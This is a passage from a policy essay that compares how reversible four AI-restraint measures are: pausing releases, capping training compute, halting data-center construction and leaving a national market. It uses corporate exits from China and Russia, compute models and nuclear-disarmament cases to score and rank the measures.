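At the time Google had roughly a third of the Chinese search market, and its local rival Baidu had most of the rest. Google kept research and advertising staff in the country, and the authorities renewed its license to operate a website there that July. Its share of searches still dwindled, and from 2014 China blocked nearly all of its services.

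Google later built a prototype of a censored search app for China, code-named Dragonfly. When the press revealed it in August 2018, more than a thousand employees signed a protest letter, and American politicians objected. An executive told a Senate committee in July 2019 that the company had ended the project.

Google clearly still had the know-how to return, since it ran the world's leading search engine throughout, but it lacked Beijing's approval to launch and, by then, had little support at home. Its original reason for leaving made returning harder, because employees who had been proud of the 2010 decision saw Dragonfly as a betrayal of it. A lab that leaves a country on principle could face the same objection from its own staff, whom it doesn't control either.

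### Buyback options in Russia

Companies that left Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 had mixed motives. Sanctions made some business impossible, and customers and employees at home pressed them to go, but many could legally have stayed. Several sold their operations with an option to buy them back.

| Company | Buyer | Option |
|---|---|---|
| McDonald's | A local licensee | 15 years from 2022 |
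| Renault, for its stake in the carmaker AvtoVAZ | A state research institute | Six years from 2022 |
| Mazda, for its share of a joint venture | Its Russian partner | Three years from 2022 |
| Hyundai | A Russian investment company | Two years from January 2024 |

By early 2026, no large Western company was publicly known to have used such an option. Mazda's and Hyundai's options had expired, and both carmakers were still outside Russia.

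Renault reportedly received one ruble for its AvtoVAZ stake, and Hyundai sold its business for about $100. Returning would cost far more. In 2025, the head of AvtoVAZ said that Renault would have to make up for the more than 100 billion rubles (over $1 billion) invested since it left.

A gap between the selling and repurchase prices can keep a company out of a market even if conditions recover completely. Russia came to require foreign companies to sell at large discounts, which reached at least 60% of market value in late 2024. Suppose a company sells a plant worth $100 million for $40 million and later buys it back, unchanged, at market value. It pays $60 million more than it received, which is the kind of sunk cost that produces hysteresis.

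An option also binds only the buyer. The seller still needs permission from the Russian government, an end to the relevant sanctions, and customers. President Putin said in 2025 that Russia would not roll out the red carpet for companies wanting their old businesses back. Chinese brands had meanwhile taken more than half of new car sales. The Italian heating company Ariston recovered its Russian subsidiary in March 2025, but Ariston had never sold it. The state had seized it a year earlier and returned it by decree.

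These companies had factories and restaurants in a country at war, so a software company leaving a friendly country would face less difficulty than they did. The case is still useful evidence for an AI lab considering buyback options as a cheap way to keep its exit reversible, because the options were worth least in the circumstances that had made the companies leave.

### How easily would customers switch back?

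A software company has good reasons to expect an easier return. It has no factory to buy back, and it can turn API access back on within a day. Many AI developers use the same request format, so a customer may be able to try another model by changing a few lines of code. Italy's regulator let ChatGPT back after four weeks, which gave rivals almost no time to replace it.

The investment firm Menlo Ventures reported in mid-2025 that only 11% of businesses had switched model vendors in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to newer models from the same vendor. At that rate, about 30% would switch at least once in three years (1 − 0.89³), so a returning lab that relied on ordinary turnover would regain customers slowly.

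The same firm estimated that OpenAI's share of business use had fallen from 50% to 25% in about a year and a half, while Anthropic's had risen to 32%. Menlo invests in Anthropic, so its market estimates deserve some caution. The two findings are compatible because a lab can gain share from new spending, or become a customer's second vendor, without anyone dropping the first. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 corporate technology chiefs the same year and found that 37% used five or more models.

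Its respondents also said that switching was getting harder as companies built agents, systems in which a model carries out many steps in sequence. Changing the model can disrupt any of those steps, so engineers have to retest the whole sequence. Agents have become much more common since 2025, so these surveys probably overstate how easily business customers can switch now. Switching is still trivial for someone who occasionally asks a chatbot questions.

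The argument that re-entry is easy is therefore strongest when the lab returns soon, with a better model than its rivals', to a country that lets customers choose. Chinese companies paid triple for H200s, which shows that demand can stay strong during a supplier's absence if local products are still inferior. That demand didn't help Nvidia much, because those customers needed their government's permission to buy.

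### Scoring the withdrawal

The ratings below are judgments about an AI lab that leaves one large country for a year. The withdrawal counts as reversed once the lab regains the market share it had there.

| Step | Time to restore | Cost to restore | Third-party dependence | Decay of tacit capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing new customers | Low to moderate: months of new sales | Low: marketing and discounts | Moderate: newcomers may have chosen rivals | Very low |
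| Cutting off existing customers | Moderate to high: contracts have to run out | Moderate: discounts and help with integrations | High: each customer decides | Low |
| Closing local operations | High: a year or more | Moderate to high: offices, hiring and compliance | High: regulators as well as customers | Moderate: local staff and their contacts are gone |
| Selling local operations | Very high: years, if ever | High: repurchase at market value | Very high: the buyer, customers and perhaps two governments | Moderate to high: the team works for the buyer |

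Third-party dependence would be very high in every row if the host government wanted to replace foreign AI with its own. The know-how ratings are fairly low because the lab keeps building and selling models elsewhere. It loses mainly local knowledge, such as what a regulator insists on in practice or how a country's hospitals buy software.

A lab that wants an easy return could refuse only new customers, or give existing ones a year's notice and promise them the same terms if it comes back. It could also leave them with a local partner, like 21Vianet, which served Microsoft's customers in China. But the partner would keep running the models, so the withdrawal that is easiest to undo might barely reduce AI use in that country.

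## Can the four measures be ranked?

A release pause is easier to undo than most of the alternatives. The other three measures have no single order, because each is hard to undo for a different reason. The answer also depends on the version of each measure, so the comparison below uses these four, each lasting a year:

- A lab voluntarily holds back its new models.
- A company limits capability research to 15% of its compute, with a fixed end date.
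- A government halts new data center sites until a fixed date but lets builders finish the ones under way.
- A lab cuts off its existing customers in one large country.

The scores convert the earlier ratings into numbers, from 1 for very low difficulty to 5 for very high, so "low to moderate" becomes 2.5. The year-long release pause scores half a point worse on cost and third parties than the earlier pause of a few months, because more customers would sign with competitors. The range in brackets covers other versions of the measure, such as a ceiling on run size or the sale of local operations. Confidence is high if a close case supports the score, medium if the support comes from a model or a more distant case, and low if the score rests mostly on reasoning.

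| Measure | Time | Cost | Third parties | Know-how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing releases | 2 (1–2), high | 2.5 (2–3), low | 3 (2–4), medium | 1 (1–2), medium |
| Capping training | 3.5 (2–4), medium | 3 (1–4), low | 3 (2–4), medium | 2.5 (1–4), low |
| Halting construction | 3 (2–4), medium | 2.5 (2–4), medium | 4 (3–5), high | 2 (2–3), low |
| Leaving a market | 3.5 (2–5), medium | 3 (2–4), medium | 4 (3–5), medium | 2 (1–4), medium |

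The measures also differ in what counts as reversing them. A release pause is reversed once a frontier model is on sale again, but a lab that left a market has to regain its whole market share. The construction halt has an easy target, because builders only have to get as much work under way as before. If they also had to make up the compute lost during the halt, its time score would probably rise from 3 to 4.

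### Which comparisons hold on every dimension

One measure dominates another when it is at least as reversible on every dimension and more reversible on at least one. In four of the six pairs, one measure dominates the other.

| Pair | Result |
|---|---|
| Release pause and training cap | The pause dominates; they tie on third parties |
| Release pause and construction halt | The pause dominates; they tie on cost |
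| Release pause and leaving a market | The pause dominates, with a better score on all four |
| Construction halt and leaving a market | The halt dominates; they tie on third parties and know-how |
| Training cap and construction halt | Neither: the cap is better on third parties, the halt on everything else |
| Training cap and leaving a market | Neither: the cap is better on third parties, leaving is better on know-how |

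This is a partial order, in which only some pairs are ranked. The release pause comes first and the construction halt comes before leaving a market, but the training cap could go anywhere after the release pause. Three complete rankings are therefore consistent with the scores. Choosing among them requires a judgment that the scores don't determine, about how much extra dependence on outsiders is as bad as a given loss of know-how.

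Even the four clear results depend on which version of each measure is compared. If a regulator has to approve the end of a release pause, the pause's third-party score rises to 4 and it no longer dominates the training cap. A waiting period before a lab uses new models for research costs less to undo than a release pause and depends less on others, but making up the accumulated delay takes longer. A lab that only refuses new customers can reverse course more easily than a country that halts new construction, which is the opposite of the result in the table. None of the four results would hold if each measure could fall anywhere within its range.

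Some of the differences are also very small. If half a point counts as a tie, the training cap comes second, and leaving a market and the construction halt are joint third, which may be a fairer use of such rough scores. However, the cap is half a point worse than the halt on three dimensions, and someone could reasonably think that together these outweigh its one-point advantage on third parties.

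### Combining the scores

A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight for how much that dimension matters, then adds the results. The weights here add up to 1, so the total stays on the same scale as the scores. The alternative is to judge each measure by its worst dimension alone.

| Measure | Equal weights | 0.4 on third parties, 0.2 on the rest | 0.5 on know-how, 0.1 on third parties, 0.2 on the rest | Worst dimension |
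|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing releases | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 3 |
| Capping training | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Halting construction | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Leaving a market | 3.1 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 4 |

The training cap ranks third with equal weights, second when third parties matter most and last when know-how matters most. These three sets of weights produce the only three rankings that the partial order allows. No set of positive weights can reverse a dominance result, because a measure that is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one always has the lower total.

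The points at which the order flips are easy to find. If *p* is the weight on third parties, the cap's total minus the halt's is

0.5(1 − *p*) − *p* = 0.5 − 1.5*p*.

The cap is harder to undo than the halt when *p* is below one third, and easier when *p* is above one third. The cap is harder to undo than leaving a market only if know-how has more than twice the weight of third parties. A rich lab that can outbid others for chips but can't influence regulators would put a high weight on third parties, and so prefer the cap. A small lab whose ability depends on a dozen engineers might put a high weight on know-how instead, and so prefer one of the other measures.

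A single uncertain score can have the same effect. The cap's know-how score is 2.5, but its range runs from 1 to 4 and confidence is low. With equal weights, a score of 1 would put the cap second and a score of 4 would put it last.

Weighted sums also let a good score make up for a bad one, which is sometimes unreasonable. A cheap restart doesn't help a lab if its regulator won't allow it. The worst-dimension rule avoids this problem and puts the cap ahead of the halt. But it uses only each measure's worst score, so it ranks the construction halt equal to leaving a market, although the halt is faster and cheaper to undo. It also makes single design choices seem very important. If the government let grid studies and permit applications continue during the halt, the third-party score might fall from 4 to 3. The halt's worst score would then equal that of the release pause, and the halt would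 dominate the training cap.

Nuclear inspectors have struggled to set a general standard for whether material can be recovered. The International Atomic Energy Agency can stop monitoring nuclear material once it is "practically irrecoverable", but Mayhew and colleagues describe failed attempts to define what would make recovery uneconomic. Two agency staff members proposed technical criteria in 1991 but conceded that universal ones were unrealistic because waste varies so much in form and concentration. A universal weighting of the four measures for AI restraint would probably fail for the same reason, since labs and governments differ at least as much.

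### Six weeks, one year, three years

The measures become harder to undo at different rates. These scores are also judgments, listed in the order time, cost, third parties and know-how.

| Measure | Six weeks | One year | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing releases | 1.5, 1.5, 2, 1 | 2, 2.5, 3, 1 | 2.5, 3.5, 3.5, 2 |
| Capping training | 2, 2, 2, 1.5 | 3.5, 3, 3, 2.5 | 4.5, 4, 3.5, 3.5 |
| Halting construction | 2, 1, 2.5, 1 | 3, 2.5, 4, 2 | 4, 3.5, 4, 3 |
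| Leaving a market | 3, 2.5, 3.5, 1 | 3.5, 3, 4, 2 | 4, 3.5, 4.5, 2.5 |

With equal weights, the score for leaving a market rises from 2.5 after six weeks to 3.6 after three years, while the score for the training cap rises from 1.9 to 3.9. Leaving does much of its damage at the start, when customers have to find another supplier and competitors can sign them to long contracts. A six-week cap does very little harm to a lab, but a three-year cap can disperse its team and leave it several model generations behind.

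At six weeks, the release pause no longer dominates the construction halt, because a short halt to new sites costs almost nothing to undo. The one large risk is that developers miss a yearly grid deadline, which would raise the halt's time score to about 4 and make it the hardest of the four measures to undo by the worst-dimension rule.

After three years, the release pause still dominates the other three measures, but no other pair has a clear order. Under the worst-dimension rule, the cap is easier to undo than the construction halt after one year but harder after three.

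The cap's time score rises steeply because extra compute can make up only a limited amount of lost time. In Gan's takeoff model, a lab has 18 months of work left at full speed. If it stops completely at the start, it later makes up 64% of a six-week stop, 56% of a one-year stop and 40% of a three-year stop, which leaves it 21.6 months late. The lab can never make up more than 18 months, however long the stop lasts or however much compute accumulates, because the remaining work would have taken only 18 months without the stop.

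### When one measure makes another harder to undo

Each score applies to a measure taken on its own. A training cap is much harder to recover from if construction also stops, because a lab catches up by using compute that arrived during the cap.

Gan's equations can be extended to show the effect. Suppose a government halts construction for a year, and compute growth stops for a year as a result. If builders may finish the sites under way, compute keeps growing for the first 12 months and stops growing in the second year. If work on half-built sites must stop too, compute stops growing at once. The table gives the delay in reaching the scenario's final milestone.

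| Growth in compute | Training continues | Training stops for the first 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Uninterrupted | None | 5.2 months |
| Gap in the second year | 1.2 months | 9.5 months |
| Gap in the first year | 7.1 months | 12 months |

Halting new sites delays the lab by only 1.2 months if training continues, because the shortage begins six months before the lab would have finished. If training has also stopped, the same halt adds 4.3 months, because most of the lab's remaining work then falls in the year of the shortage. Together the two measures delay the lab by 9.5 months, more than the 6.4 months their separate delays add up to. If the shortage starts immediately, however, the combined delay is slightly less than the sum.

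The model may understate the importance of compute. In Gan's equations, a tenfold cut in research compute makes research about 3.2 times slower. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates that AI takeoff would be about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) instead models the length of the tasks AI can complete, and finds that halving the growth of compute halves the growth in task length. That result assumes that better algorithms depend on compute for experiments. This assumption is contestable, and it rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

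Other combinations can also be harder to reverse than the individual measures. A release pause is easy to undo mainly because a newer model is ready when the pause ends, and a training cap would remove that advantage. A lab that leaves a large market while holding back new models loses two sources of income, so it may be unable to afford to keep its team. An actor planning several measures should therefore score them together.

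### Do the four dimensions overlap?

Lost know-how makes a restart slower and more expensive, so the scheme may count it twice. If the dimensions were unrelated and no scores tied, one measure would dominate the other in only one pair in eight, since the same measure would have to score better on all four dimensions (2 × ½⁴). One measure dominates in four of the six pairs, which suggests that the dimensions overlap. However, three of those four pairs include the release pause, which stops less than the other measures do.

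Ritchie treats the equipment, skills, shared beliefs and institutions of a weapons program as parts of one network, which is another reason to expect the four measures to overlap.

One remedy is to score time and cost as if the team were still intact, and count delay or expense from lost skills only under know-how. Another is to drop know-how and widen the ranges for time and cost. The training cap then ranks as more reversible than leaving a market, because the two tie on time and cost and the cap depends less on outsiders. The cap and the construction halt still can't be clearly ranked. Know-how seems worth keeping as a separate dimension because its loss is easy to overlook, but the cap's disadvantage on it deserves little weight.

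### Political will and changing norms

Political will might seem to be a fifth measure. Christopher Ford, a former US arms control official, argues in a 2024 speech published by New Paradigms Forum that politics does more than treaty clauses or inspections to make disarmament last. Argentina and Brazil ended their nuclear weapons programs as both moved from military rule to democracy. South Africa dismantled its weapons around the end of apartheid, as the Communist threat that had worried its white government was disappearing. These are only three cases, but in each the reason for wanting the weapons had weakened.

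A change in what people consider acceptable could have a similar effect. Wilton Park's *Moving forward on Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) describes a conference discussion of whether stigma could reduce the value that states place on nuclear weapons. If the public came to see frontier training as reckless, a lab would find it harder to hire researchers and win permission to restart. The know-how and third-party scores already cover those effects.

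The four measures don't cover a government that could restart but no longer wants to. That unwillingness affects the decision to end a restraint rather than the difficulty of restoring what it stopped, so it is better to estimate the chance of revocation separately than to add a fifth score. For example, a cap that takes six months to recover from but has only an even chance of repeal may well outlast a halt that takes 18 months to recover from but ends on a fixed date.

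That chance is hard to estimate years ahead. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* says that political will for restraint could change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world. Such a change could make all four measures harder to undo without necessarily changing their ranking.

### Why relative position needs its own score

An actor's standing against its rivals depends largely on what the rivals do. A training cap may leave the labs' order unchanged if they all stop together, but a lab that stops alone can lose its lead, even with the same chips, staff and permits.

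The loss also depends on which rival a company's lead is measured against. In the essay announcing Anthropic's six-week delay, which StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei wrote that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is an eighth to a quarter of such a lead, but it would be half of a three-month lead over an American competitor.

A measure that is slow to reverse can still protect an actor's position. In Gan's model of two countries, if the leader stops completely, the follower overtakes it after 12 months, but this never happens if the leader keeps 0.86% of its compute in capability research. The 15% cap is far above that level, although the leader's margin would still shrink. The model's result depends on the follower getting most of its progress from the leader, so it hardly applies to two labs that are equally good at research.

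### A weak measure is easy to undo

A more basic limitation of the scheme is that a measure that restrains almost nothing will score very well. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) examines an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower number is better. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone.

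A lab could keep its chips and most of its research going under such a limit, which would improve the limit's scores for time and know-how. The limit would score worse on dependence on others, because the developers would have to agree that they had reached the milestone. Larsen and his co-authors think it would do some good but less than other proposals, partly because labs could game it. For example, a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable and still predict ordinary text badly. Labs that evaded the limit this way would have almost nothing to restore when it ended.

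Reversibility therefore has to be weighed against what a measure achieves while in force. A waiting period does well on both counts because it is easy to lift and, by Gould and Bostock's estimate, delays superintelligence by more than twice its length.

### Is more reversible better?

Ford thinks disarmament advocates are wrong to treat irreversibility as a goal. He calls strict irreversibility a fiction, because a country that built nuclear weapons once could do so again, and more easily the second time. That leaves questions of degree, such as how long rearmament would take and how much it would cost.

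Ford also argues that restraint can be easier to accept when it is reversible. When the United States cut its arsenal after the Cold War, it kept some of the retired warheads in storage in case relations worsened. He believes that without this reserve the cuts would have been slower and might have stopped much sooner. The United States also let its weapons factories shrink until they could do little more than maintain the existing arsenal. Ford fears that this has encouraged Russia and China to build up their own arsenals, since they know the United States would struggle to respond.

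The argument about the reserve is plausible, but nobody can observe what Washington would have done without a reserve. The argument about Russia and China is weaker, because both have other reasons to want more weapons. Applied to AI, Ford's reasoning suggests that a lab would agree to slow down sooner, and by more, if it could keep the chips and staff needed to resume.

The usual reply is that a step an actor can easily undo doesn't reassure anyone else. Mayhew and his co-authors point out that if a country can rebuild the weapons it gave up, the agreement loses some or all of its effect. The stored warheads that reassured American officials also meant Russia couldn't count on the cuts to last. Competitors would have the same doubt about a pause that a lab could end in an afternoon.

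Some writers hope that the ability to rearm could keep the peace, because each country would know that the others could rearm too if it cheated. Jonathan Schell built a plan for abolishing nuclear weapons on this idea in 1984. Ford doubts that it would work, as did the strategist Thomas Schelling. *The Irreversibility Paradox* warns that as soon as one country appeared to be rearming, the others would rush to do the same.

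A deep cut is worth more than a shallow one if everyone complies, but it leaves a country more exposed if a rival cheats, so it requires closer inspection. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work the study draws on, argue that inspections can reveal military secrets along with violations. States that won't accept such inspections can settle for shallow limits, which leave them able to respond to cheating but are easy to reverse. They can also ban a weapon completely without inspections, as they did with biological weapons in 1972. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had kept an offensive program.

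Gan's model of an AI pause shows how easily fear of cheating can rule out a deep agreement. At the start of the pause, the most monitoring that the two governments would pay for has about a 49% chance of catching a secret program in time. A 32% chance is enough to make cheating unprofitable under Gan's payoffs. But a government might refuse to accept even a one-in-ten chance that its rival would succeed. The monitoring it would need costs about three and a half times what either side gains from pausing, so it would have to settle for a limit mild enough that it could tolerate cheating.

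A restraint that is easy to undo can also fail to provide useful time. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* warns that pausing and then resuming before the most dangerous period may not lengthen that period and could shorten it. It recommends measures that a regulator can tighten or loosen gradually, such as a cap that rises at an adjustable rate. The regulator could then correct a mistake without letting labs use all their accumulated compute at once.

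How reversible a restraint should be therefore depends on its purpose. A lab that slows down alone because it isn't sure its next model is safe has good reason to keep its team and chips ready. Governments that want each other to stop need some assurance that neither can quickly gain a dangerous lead. They can get part of that assurance by making the agreement more valuable instead of destroying capacity. In Gan's model, an agreement that also commits both countries to verified safety research remains supportable until month 25.5 instead of 18.9, and neither country has to give up anything it would need to restart.
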